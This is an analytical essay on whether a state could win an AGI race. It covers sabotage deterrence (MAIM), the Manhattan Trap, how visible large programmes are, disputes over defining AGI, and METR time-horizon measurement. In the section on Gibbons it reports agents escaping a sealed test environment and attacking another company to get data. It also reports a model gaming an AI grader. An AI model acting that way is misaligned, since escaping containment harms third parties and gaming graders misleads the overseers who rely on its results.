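The best-known version of this argument is *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that rivals will sabotage any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. The paper calls the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power could still destroy the other after suffering a first strike. But a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state would act first to stop a project it considered dangerous. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a later defence of the idea, compares this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear development.

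Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three premises. He is a researcher at the AI policy institute IAPS, and for simplicity he treats the United States as the leader and China as the rival:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. China therefore attacks American AI development and delays it by at least six months.
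3. The United States backs down rather than risk a world war.

The mildest attacks Delaney considers are cyberattacks on training runs and data centres. China could also secretly hire criminals to cut fibre-optic cables or damage grid connections. It could assassinate leading researchers or fire conventional missiles at data centres. The most extreme option is a nuclear explosion high above the United States, which would destroy electronics across much of the country. He thinks attacks become much less likely as they get more severe.

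Delaney puts the probability of the first premise at about 70%, and of the other two at about 60% each if the preceding ones hold, which gives about 25% for all three. These are one analyst's judgements, and changing each by ten points would raise the result to 39% or lower it to 15%. The 25% also requires Washington to back down, which matters more for peace than for who comes first. On Delaney's figures, there is a 42% chance that China feels threatened and delays the American programme by at least six months, whether or not Washington then backs down.

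Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. A delay that long is plausible for a single site, given the cheap attack that Harris and Harris described. A programme with several sites would lose less, although rivals could also target its suppliers.

### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that two beliefs held by people who want to race make racing self-defeating. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that states are rational, care most about their own survival, and understand what superintelligence could do. The paper does not claim that these beliefs are true.

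A country could gain a decisive advantage only if its AI improved very fast, since rivals could keep pace with gradual improvement or see the result coming and intervene. Superintelligence would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, because otherwise a losing state could still threaten to destroy the winner's cities. But a state that understood this would see a rival's project as a threat to its existence. It would keep up if it could steal the project's research, and would have a reason to attack if it couldn't.

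Katzke and Futerman consider three ways out:

- The rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then, they argue, there would be no race to win.
- The programme might stay secret, which they think is unlikely at the scale required.
- The rivals might believe they could win and so prefer not to risk a war. This requires a close race, in which the programme could not count on coming first.

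The argument against relying on rivals' ignorance is weaker than it looks. A government might race because its rivals haven't yet understood the stakes, hoping to finish before they do. It only needs to believe that they would understand eventually. The dilemma is strongest late in a programme, when rivals would find its results hard to ignore.

Katzke and Futerman think a rival might choose a limited attack with cyber or conventional weapons, hoping the United States would not answer with nuclear ones. They cite a war game about AI races in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This is some evidence that the incentives are real, though the players were not risking their own cities. A state would also fail to win if it lost control of its own superintelligence, and Katzke and Futerman argue that a rapid leap in ability would leave little time to work out how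 to control the system.

They conclude that states would do better to hold back, provided they trust each other to do the same. In their illustrative model, each state scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, its expected score is 10*p* for holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) for racing, so holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine.

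This depends heavily on how much a state would gain by racing alone. If the gain were worth 9 instead of 2, *p* would have to be above one half. If it were worth more than 10, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and the race would be a prisoner's dilemma. A RAND study finds that the race to AGI could take this form. Katzke and Futerman give racing alone a low score because they expect war, loss of control or the collapse of democracy to spoil the victory. Leaders who doubt those dangers would have much more reason to start a programme.

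Both papers are mainly about superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman accept that a state might gain its advantage from AGI by using it throughout its economy rather than by developing it first. Rivals would then have less reason to attack an AGI programme, but being first would also be worth less. The case for sabotage is strongest if AGI would quickly lead to something much more powerful.

### Why a large project is hard to hide

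An AGI programme that relied on large training runs would need buildings, power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Almost all the electricity the chips draw turns into heat, which the site has to release. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that this heat and the size of the buildings make it hard to put data centres underground, out of easy reach of conventional weapons. Katzke and Futerman add that rivals can monitor energy use, supply chains and the activity of researchers.

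Moving the work to the desert, as the Manhattan Project did with its laboratory at Los Alamos, would not protect it from sabotage. A remote site is still visible from above, and attacking it would risk killing fewer civilians. Supporters of MAIM recommend remote sites because they want sabotage to be possible without starting a war.

A rival can see a data centre without knowing what its chips are doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of China stockpiling advanced chips for a nationwide cloud service, which American officials might mistake for a sprint to superintelligence. Rivals could also make the opposite mistake and miss a better algorithm because they counted only buildings and chips. DeepSeek built its R1 model, released in January 2025, with much less infrastructure than American companies used for their frontier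 models, and senior American officials said the result surprised them.

A state could also make its programme harder to detect or attack. Katzke and Futerman accept that secrecy would be easier if developers learned to spread a training run across many sites or to use far fewer chips. Delaney also considers hardened underground data centres, but expects them to take so much time and money that China might catch up before they were finished. In the near term, then, a government could probably hide how far it had got, but not that it was running a very large programme.

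### Would rivals strike in time?

For sabotage to work, rivals have to recognise the danger while they can still stop it. AI Frontiers doubts that they would. A laboratory could make a breakthrough faster than foreign intelligence agencies could confirm it, and those agencies have many laboratories to watch, including at least a dozen American ones by its count. A single national programme would be easier to watch, because it would have the best researchers and most of the chips. It might therefore be easier to deter than the private companies it replaced.

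The dispute over speed is about how quickly AI systems could reach superintelligence once they can do AI research without people. In *Refining MAIM*, a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis argues that this might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, which would leave plenty of time. Nobody has observed the process, so both positions rest on models and judgement. Hendrycks and Khoja also suggest that governments could agree on earlier warning signs if the automation of AI research came too late to serve as one.

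Rivals also have to be willing to act. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looked harmless. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and cyberattacks may not be enough to stop a programme. But governments have taken such risks before, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly, which implies that a programme would be in most danger shortly before it succeeded.

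Delaney also points out that many influential people in China are sceptical that language models will lead to superintelligence. A government that shared their doubts might not prepare an attack at all. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies routinely spy on foreign AI work and prepare cyberattacks, so they wouldn't need to believe in superintelligence to be ready.

American leaders might not believe the threat either. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, and that no obvious line separates acceptable AI research from a bid for dominance. The United States could expand its data centres a little at a time without ever giving China a clear moment to act. Hendrycks and Khoja don't think a precise line is necessary. American generals have suggested they might answer a cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons if it were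 destructive enough. They haven't said how destructive, yet nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. The comparison has limits, because an attack on a power grid is a single event that everyone would notice, while AI research advances in small steps.

Even a believable threat might not stop a determined government. Researchers at RAND, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, point out that a state that gives up its programme loses it just as surely as one that is attacked, so it might as well carry on and hope to avoid an attack. Sabotage could still work even if deterrence failed, because a government that ignored the threat could lose its data centres or spend so much on protecting them that its research slowed down.

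In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, a situation they consider dangerously unstable. The secure data centre that Harris and Harris want might therefore protect a programme from the most likely attacks but leave a frightened rival to choose between doing nothing and starting a war.

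### How long a lead lasts

Rivals may not need to attack if they can catch up. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were four months behind the frontier. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated a gap of four to seven months, but only on cyber tasks. If a leader was four months ahead and sabotage delayed it by six, a rival that kept working would overtake it.

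These figures may not apply to a secret programme, because they come from models that outsiders can test. A government could keep its best model to itself, so its real lead might be longer than outsiders could measure. The gap could also grow if one programme had several times as much computing power as any other. Wildeford and Delaney nonetheless use the small gap between the United States and China to question whether either could gain a decisive advantage, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*.

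A rival could shorten the gap by stealing model weights. The evidence for this danger is mostly about weak defences. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most laboratories remarkably lax, and Harris and Harris believe China already has access to American laboratories. Katzke and Futerman cite the Manhattan Project as a secret programme that leaked key information to the Soviet Union. This evidence makes a successful theft plausible, but none of it documents a state stealing a frontier model.

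Preventing theft also has drawbacks. Katzke and Futerman expect that watching staff closely and cutting computers off from outside networks would be expensive and would discourage talented people from joining. Gathering everything in one secure place would also let a single attack do more damage.

A country that stole a model's weights would not become an equal competitor. It would have a copy of one model at one moment, and would still need chips to run it and people who can improve it. Delaney notes that China might fall behind even with the same models because it has less computing power. Computing power matters most if AI does the research, since a country with more chips can run more copies of the model and test more ideas.

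Rivals can also copy abilities without breaking in. In distillation, a developer sends another company's model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. In early 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing this. DeepSeek's developers attributed the success of their R1 model partly to better algorithms, and outsiders can't tell how much distillation and better algorithms each contributed. A secret programme could largely prevent distillation by not offering its models to the public, though it would lose revenue and feedback from customers.

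### Turning months into a decisive lead

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the leading countries may be only months apart, but think automated research could make those months decisive. In what they call an "intelligence recursion", AI systems would do all the work of designing their successors, instead of only assisting human researchers as they do now. They quote Altman on the possibility of doing "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month".

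At the slower of those speeds, research goes ten times as fast as before. Suppose a programme automates its research four months before its nearest rival. By the time the rival does the same, the programme has made progress that would have taken 40 months at the old pace. If both continue at the same speed, the rival is still only four months behind, but the gap between what their systems can do is far greater than before. During those months, the leader might be able to disable the rival's programme or develop weapons that the rival can't counter.

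To pull far ahead of its rivals, a national programme would need AI that automates nearly every stage of research, because any stage that still needs people would limit the speed of the rest. It would also need enough chips to run both the AI researchers and their experiments. Progress would have to continue well beyond human ability, and rivals must not be able to steal each improved model as it appears. A programme that met only some of these conditions might move faster for a while without pulling far ahead.

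The leader would then have to turn better AI into power over other countries. Rendall and colleagues note the sceptics' point that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they have much effect. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that a nuclear power could take countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Delaney thinks an attempt to disable a whole nuclear arsenal would probably miss some weapons, leaving perhaps dozens for retaliation. If so, a country could be far ahead in AI and still be unable to dictate terms.

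Economic dominance would not require disarming anyone. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) sets out a framework for distinguishing temporary first-mover gains from self-reinforcing advantages. AGI may differ from earlier general-purpose technologies in ways that let a leader keep its advantage. For example, automated research might extend the lead if a better model produces the next improvement sooner. But the leader's gains could fade if rivals can buy or copy most of the benefits.

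Rivals could also prepare to live with another country's lead. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, rather than join an all-out race. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* likewise recommends mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. China could take the same advice, and if its defences worked, an American programme that reached AGI first would gain much less.

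The speed of progress affects all these arguments. If AI went from automating research to superintelligence in a few weeks, rivals might have no time to react, and a lead of months could be enough. If the process took many years, rivals could probably copy or rebuild what the leader had. Delaney thinks a period of months to years would give China time to notice and intervene, but still give the United States a chance of a decisive lead. Sabotage would matter most in that case. A national programme might therefore secure a lasting win either by progressing very fast or by protecting itself through a longer and more dangerous period.

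### A programme run by several countries

A national programme could reduce the number of its rivals by letting some of them join. Forethought compares a programme run by the United States alone with one run by a coalition of democracies, and thinks the coalition might gain a larger lead by combining its members' resources. The founding members would include the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. In the coalition, the United States would share the costs, draw on more countries' researchers and get the first claim on advanced chips. If it worked alone, its partners might withhold equipment or sell it to China.

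The coalition would also give outsiders a reason not to interfere. Countries that agreed to stop training frontier models would receive equity in the project, cheap but restricted access to its models, and a promise that the members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. These terms might satisfy a country with little chance of building AGI itself. They are less likely to satisfy China, which would have to give up its own frontier models and trust a promise that nobody could easily enforce once the coalition had superintelligence. Forethought would encourage China to join, but not as a founding member, because it presumes the United States would refuse that arrangement.

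More members would also mean more delay and more people who could leak secrets. Forethought acknowledges that bureaucracy could make the coalition fall behind its competitors. To limit this, the United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as whether to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. That could be too slow if a rival were only a few months behind.

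Forethought's security plan would divide the encrypted model weights among the founding members, if that proves technically possible, so that two-thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model. A spy in one government could not steal the whole model from that government's share. Half the data centres would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries, so no single attack would destroy them all. The leaders of every founding country would also have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. The switches are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project, but they would also let an ally halt the project during a race.

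## The case that AGI is not a target a programme can aim at

People who disagree about whether a government, a company or nobody would win the race to AGI mostly agree that a programme could reach it. Critics of that assumption make two objections. The first is that nobody could tell when a programme had finished, because AGI has no clear sign of success like a bomb exploding or a landing on the Moon. The second is that today's methods don't lead to AGI, so spending more on them wouldn't produce it.

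### No equivalent of a detonation

In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AGI is not a finish line. They think the atomic bomb made sense as a target because an explosion left no doubt that the Manhattan Project had worked, and because the bomb changed the war and world politics almost at once. They expect neither to be true of AGI. A programme would therefore have "no way to know when the goal has been reached", or how much more it needs to spend.

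Narayanan and Kapoor find a fault in each common way of defining AGI. OpenAI's 2018 definition requires systems to outperform people at most economically valuable work, but whether a system does so depends partly on choices made outside the laboratory. However capable an AI system was, it could not replace a medical researcher unless society let it run large experiments on people. A programme using this definition might have to wait years for its system to spread through the economy before knowing whether it had succeeded. Other definitions require a system to truly understand and reason as people do, but nobody can reliably observe this. Most definitions rely on test scores, which are easy to check, but developers can raise them without making a system more useful.

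Uneven ability makes it harder to decide what counts as AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine an improved version of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, that could play superhuman chess by downloading a chess engine but could not learn a new skill from experience without further training. Much newer models are still uneven. The commentator Zvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. An average score would hide such a weakness. If AGI had to match people at everything, a single persistent weakness could postpone it indefinitely.

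Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AGI to have little immediate effect, because electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to spread through the economy. This argument is weaker against a national programme, because they leave out military AI, and military power is a large part of why governments might race. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, describes an advantage that wouldn't take decades to arrive. The first country whose AI is good at finding software flaws could repair its own systems and plant hidden weaknesses in an opponent's. He calls it "significant but perishable", and thinks the American defence establishment is too passive to seize it.

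### Limits of the nuclear comparison

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that even the crudest nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas AI's strategic value rises gradually. If so, it may be unclear what reaching AGI first would mean. One country could lead in cyber operations and another in robotics without either crossing a decisive threshold.

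Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, an article on the national security site War on the Rocks, accepts that the nuclear comparison highlights the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person. But she thinks the comparison fails on safekeeping, because states guard their warheads and control who can use them, while AI companies depend on spreading their models widely, and the models keep gaining abilities. A programme that built one good model would have to keep improving it to stay ahead. However, a government laboratory wouldn't have to sell its models, so a national programme could avoid some of the problems Gibbons describes.

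Gibbons also recounts a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI gave AI agents a task that its designers thought was impossible. The agents escaped their sealed test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face to get the information they needed. She uses the case to show how hard AI is to contain. It is also evidence that developers can misjudge their own systems, so a programme might pass an important threshold without noticing.

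In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) objects to the comparison with the Manhattan Project, arguing that private greed and risky finance drive the AI race. He repeats a colleague's point that winding down that project would not have crashed the stock market. Companies whose valuations depend on AGI have a strong incentive to declare it early. Officials who had promised AGI to a legislature would face a similar temptation, even though a government programme would have no shareholders.

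The standard for AGI has also changed over time. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reports that in 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that could read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Even companies with a great deal of money at stake have given up trying to settle when AGI has been reached. *Why there is no AGI*, by the newsletter writer natlikethat, says OpenAI's board once had a contractual right to declare AGI and end Microsoft's rights to its technology. In April 2026 the companies replaced that clause with a fixed date in 2032. A government that promised its contractors a payment on reaching AGI would invite a dispute over whether they had reached it.

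### The ARC-AGI-3 result

GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 illustrates how hard it would be to declare success. The ARC Prize Foundation designed this test to measure how well a system learns unfamiliar interactive puzzles when it gets no instructions and has to work out the rules by trying things. People can solve all the puzzles, while the best model scored about 0.5% when the foundation released the test in March 2026.

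In September, Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects the model to the puzzles. The lower score came from the standard harness that ARC Prize uses to compare different developers' models. The higher one, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* advertises, came from a harness with OpenAI's own features for managing the information a model keeps available during a long task. Both scores are correct, but the standard harness is better for comparing models, while the other may be closer to how customers use Astra. A programme with a target of 90% would have succeeded or failed depending on which harness the judges chose.

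The choice of harness also affects how fast progress appears to be. A commenter in kibae's forum thread *GPT-6 Astra* complained that the scorecard showed OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8%, although it also listed an estimate of about 30% with the harness that favoured Astra. If the commenter quoted the estimate correctly, comparing 7.8% with 99.9% exaggerates the improvement, though a rise from 30% would still be very large. Willison (2026) noted in *GPT-6 Astra* at the launch that Anthropic's Fable 5 had no published score, so the result was also little help in deciding who was ahead.

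Interpretations differed even more than the scores. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Earlier in the year he had put himself at "70 to 80% there", according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. ARC Prize said it was not claiming Astra was AGI. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh says that the test measures only one part of intelligence and that there will probably never be a single test for all of it.

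Critics can also change what counts as AGI. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* points out that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a leading sceptic, helped develop the definition in *A Definition of AGI*. He later focused on ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like superintelligence. Even criteria fixed in advance could become outdated if a programme ran for years. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, thinks Astra effectively exhausted the ARC-AGI-3 test within months of its release.

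### A narrower target

A programme could avoid many of these problems by aiming at a system that does AI research without human help. Aschenbrenner expects such a system to make progress much faster, as do Hendrycks and Khoja. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this ability as separate from AGI and think either could arrive long before the other. They doubt it would speed up research without limit, but accept they could be wrong and want early warning systems for it.

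To test for this ability, the programme could give its best researchers and the AI system equal numbers of chips and the same deadline, have each design and train a new model, and compare the two models on unfamiliar tasks. If the system won repeatedly, it would have automated at least that part of the research. The trials would be expensive, and methods that work on small models sometimes fail on large ones. Judges would also have to watch for systems that exploit the scoring. Zvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user intended.

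Reaching this narrower goal would not by itself produce AGI. A system that excels at AI research might still do poor work in a hospital or a courtroom. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that the need to collect data from people and the real world will slow research, however good the automated researchers are.

Danzig wants the government to use AI's existing, uneven abilities instead of relying on a "messianic" AGI. A programme might, for example, aim to find and repair flaws in the software that runs the power grid. Officials could measure its progress, and the country would benefit even if AGI never arrived. However, the programme would no longer be a race to AGI.

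### Whether present methods fall short

A programme with a clear target could still fail by building the wrong kind of system. Mint notes that the American government understood the exact science behind the atomic bomb. Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus think the AI industry lacks that kind of understanding and has put far too much money into large language models (LLMs), which learn mainly by predicting text.

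LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI Labs. In an April 2026 talk reported by Brown University (2026), he called the industry's bet that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". Gamble's *AI for the Real World* reports his answer on whether they would as "Absolutely no", though he accepts that LLMs are useful. His alternative is a world model, which predicts how the world will change after an action. To plan, the system would predict the results of several possible actions and choose the one most likely to achieve its goal. It would learn from video, audio, scientific measurements and other noisy data as well as text.

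LeCun's main evidence is that AI handles language better than the physical world. At Davos in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), he pointed out that AI can pass the bar exam and write code, yet there are no domestic robots or fully self-driving cars. This gap is a serious problem for a programme whose definition of AGI includes manual work, but it matters much less if the goal is to automate AI research, most of which is done on computers. LeCun also has a commercial interest, since AMI Labs has raised more than $1 billion to build the alternative.

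Marcus wants to combine neural networks, which recognise patterns well, with software that follows explicit rules. His *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* cites experiments at Tufts University on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack one piece at a time without putting a larger piece on a smaller one. On a three-block version, a combined system succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the best LLM-related robot-control model. It also solved 78% of attempts at a four-block version it hadn't seen before, while the other models solved none. Marcus reports that the combined system used nearly a hundred times less energy. But the puzzle has simple, exact rules that suit a planning program, so the result may not carry over to research or other open-ended work.

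### Which claims later results have overtaken

*The Fever Dream of Imminent 'Superintelligence' Is Finally Breaking* (Marcus, September 2025) used the disappointing launch of GPT-5 to argue that expectations were collapsing. GPT-5 is now out of date as evidence that progress had stalled. Astra's gains on ARC-AGI-3 were large even on the standard harness, and OpenAI reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relied partly on low scores on two earlier ARC-AGI tests. Its forecast could still be right, but that argument for it is now much weaker.

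According to R&D World, Marcus also argued in October 2025 that the benefits of scaling had begun to fade and that scaling laws are only observations. The newer scores don't settle this, because OpenAI credits Astra to years of research on several stages of training, and outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from extra computing power. If most of it came from new ideas, a national programme that mainly added chips would gain less than the scores suggest.

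Astra also weakens the claim that systems like it cannot understand an unfamiliar environment well enough to plan. ARC Prize found that Astra recorded the state of each puzzle, worked out what the controls did and built a compact symbolic model of the environment. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, considers this a vindication, because he has long argued that AI needs such models. He calls Astra a genuine advance but expects it to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. The puzzle scores are not evidence against that expectation or against LeCun's doubts about physical work.

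If developers keep adding whatever their models lack, the dispute may become about whether the result still counts as an LLM. A government would care more about whether its money was producing the abilities it wanted, the kind of question Levin and Maas's indicators are meant to answer. If it backed the wrong method, it could still use the same chips and power supply to train a world model, though specialised staff and training data would be harder to reuse.

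A programme could also hedge across methods. If consolidation gave it four times the computing power of the largest company's project, it could devote three-quarters of that to the leading method and still have three times as much for it as the company. The remaining quarter, equal to all the computing power of the company's project, could go to world models, combined systems or other neglected methods. However, the main training run would be smaller, and the programme's managers would have to keep funding the alternatives while the favoured method was still improving.

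## How to test whether AGI has become an engineering problem

Before paying for a programme, a government would want to know whether AGI needs more engineering or another scientific discovery. The most explicit method for finding out is in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, by John-Clark Levin, a politics researcher at the University of Cambridge, and Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar at the University of Copenhagen. They list six kinds of evidence that would show whether a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project could greatly shorten the wait for AGI. They present the list as a starting point for research rather than a finished test.

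### Runway and surface area

Levin and Maas call the period in which a national AGI project would work the "runway". By then, scientists have made the main theoretical breakthroughs, and the remaining questions are clear enough for a huge engineering effort to answer within a few years. As a rough guide, the project would take between three and a half years, like the Manhattan Project, and eight years, like Apollo, to achieve what would otherwise take more than a decade.

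The atomic bomb is an example of a project that became an engineering problem. In 1932 the United States could have spent 0.4%, 4% or even 40% of its GDP on military uses of nuclear physics and probably still not have had a working bomb by 1935, because the basic science was too immature. Nobody had yet divided the problem into parts such as enriching uranium, working the metal and shaping the explosives, so officials would not have known what to buy, as they did by 1942.

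Surface area is how far people can divide a problem into parts and work on them at the same time. A problem with a small surface area needs a series of insights, each dependent on the last, so thousands of extra researchers would mostly wait for the few who could supply them. If the surface area is large, many teams can make progress at once and extra funding speeds up the work. The runway begins when the surface area is large enough for a budget like the Manhattan Project's to make a big difference.

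### Three scenarios

In 2020, Levin and Maas thought the runway was most likely still ahead, because important elements of human thought might remain undiscovered. They also thought AI research might already be on it. In that case, GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year, fell short of human ability mainly because it was too small, and a government could have overtaken OpenAI by building a much bigger model. A third possibility was that there would never be a runway, because one unpredictable discovery would turn existing technology into AGI.

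They doubted that last possibility because the Manhattan Project, Apollo, the Human Genome Project and the Large Hadron Collider had all succeeded through large-scale engineering. This is weak evidence, since a list of megaprojects leaves out every advance that didn't need one, such as the transformer, which came from a small group of researchers.

They judged that the runway had not begun almost entirely on the basis of one of the six indicators, the behaviour of key actors such as laboratories, investors and governments. Almost no leading laboratory claimed to know all the steps to AGI, and even OpenAI avoided strong public claims that larger models would be enough. No laboratory had raised as much as several billion dollars a year, although five technology companies each spent more than $10 billion a year on research and development. There were also no credible rumours of a secret government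 project.

### Roadmapped sub-problems

A runway requires a list of sub-problems whose solutions, found by separate teams, would together produce AGI. It also requires a goal about as clear as detonating a bomb. In 2020, Levin and Maas thought researchers had probably not even formulated many of the key questions.

Researchers now have better lists of what AI systems lack, such as the ten domains in *A Definition of AGI*. But knowing that a system scores low on memory isn't enough for an engineer to know what to build.

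The most detailed breakdown, in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), covers only AI research. It reports how often coding agents, AI systems that carry out programming tasks by themselves, finish different kinds of research work without help. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the software that serves finished models to users. Managers could assign a team to each of these weaknesses. OpenAI also aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). That gives engineers a dated target, but for something narrower than AGI. Researchers such as LeCun still dispute whether the industry is working on the right kind of model for AGI, so this indicator does not yet suggest that AGI has become an engineering problem.

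### A production function for AGI

Levin and Maas also look for a "production function", a formula that relates inputs such as computing power, data and training time to an AI system's ability. A government with a reliable formula could decide how to divide its budget between chips, data and research on algorithms. OpenAI researchers published the best-known candidates, called scaling laws, in 2020. These laws describe how a language model's error in predicting text falls as developers add computing power. In a typical law, each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the reducible part of the error by the same proportion.

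The pattern is useful for planning because engineers can fit it to small training runs and estimate the error of a large one. Zvi's *AI #196* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how its models' prediction of text had improved over time and asked other companies to do the same. Because people don't buy a model for its prediction error, a production function for AGI also needs a measure of what the model can do.

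### Time horizons as a measure of ability

The most widely used measure comes from METR, a Berkeley research group that tests AI systems. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most of them it pays skilled professionals to do the work and times them. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which that chance is 50%. It measures how difficult a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent can keep running.

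*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's time-horizon estimates: four minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, three hours for GPT-5, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR (2026) calculated that the horizon doubled every 131 days for models released since 2023.

The newest time-horizon estimates are very uncertain because the best models solve most of the tasks. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 66 hours, and METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, adds that few of the tasks are very long, and that METR often had to estimate how long those would take a person. In January she forecast that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March that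 seemed much too low to her.

The horizon also depends on how reliable the agent has to be. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) puts Opus 4.6's horizon at 80% success at about 70 minutes, a tenth of its horizon at 50%. A manager who can't check every result would care more about the 80% horizon.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases,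 so a steady doubling time does not mean that each doubling is an equal step towards AGI.

A deeper problem is that METR's tasks are tidier than most work. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that software can score. METR acknowledges this and expects horizons for different kinds of economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. The human times are also closer to those of a new employee than to those of someone who knows the project. A stable trend on software tasks is some evidence about software jobs, so Witkin goes too far in concluding, in *Against the METR graph*, that the measure is almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. But it would be a mistake to read a date for AGI off the chart.

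Data from inside the companies show that the gap can be large. Naam finds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents reach 80% success on real research tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and, after his adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on general test scores and METR's trend are 41 and 33 times longer. Part of the gap arises because an expert in the field may work up to ten times as fast as the people METR pays to time tasks. Even a tenfold difference in speed would leave a gap of three or four times.

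### What the formula implies for a state

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, connect time horizons to computing power with a simple power law:

*H* = *k* × (*A* × *C*)ᵇ

In the equation *H* = *k*(*A* × *C*)^*b*, *H* is the time horizon, *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *C* is the compute used for training, and *k* and *b* are constants estimated from data. From 2018 to 2025, OpenAI's research compute grew at nearly the same rate as the horizon. METR estimated at the time that the horizon doubled every seven months, which means it grew by a factor of about 3.3 a year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency grew by a factor of about 3.5 a year. *A* × *C* therefore grew by a factor of about 11.5 a year, which makes *b* about one half.

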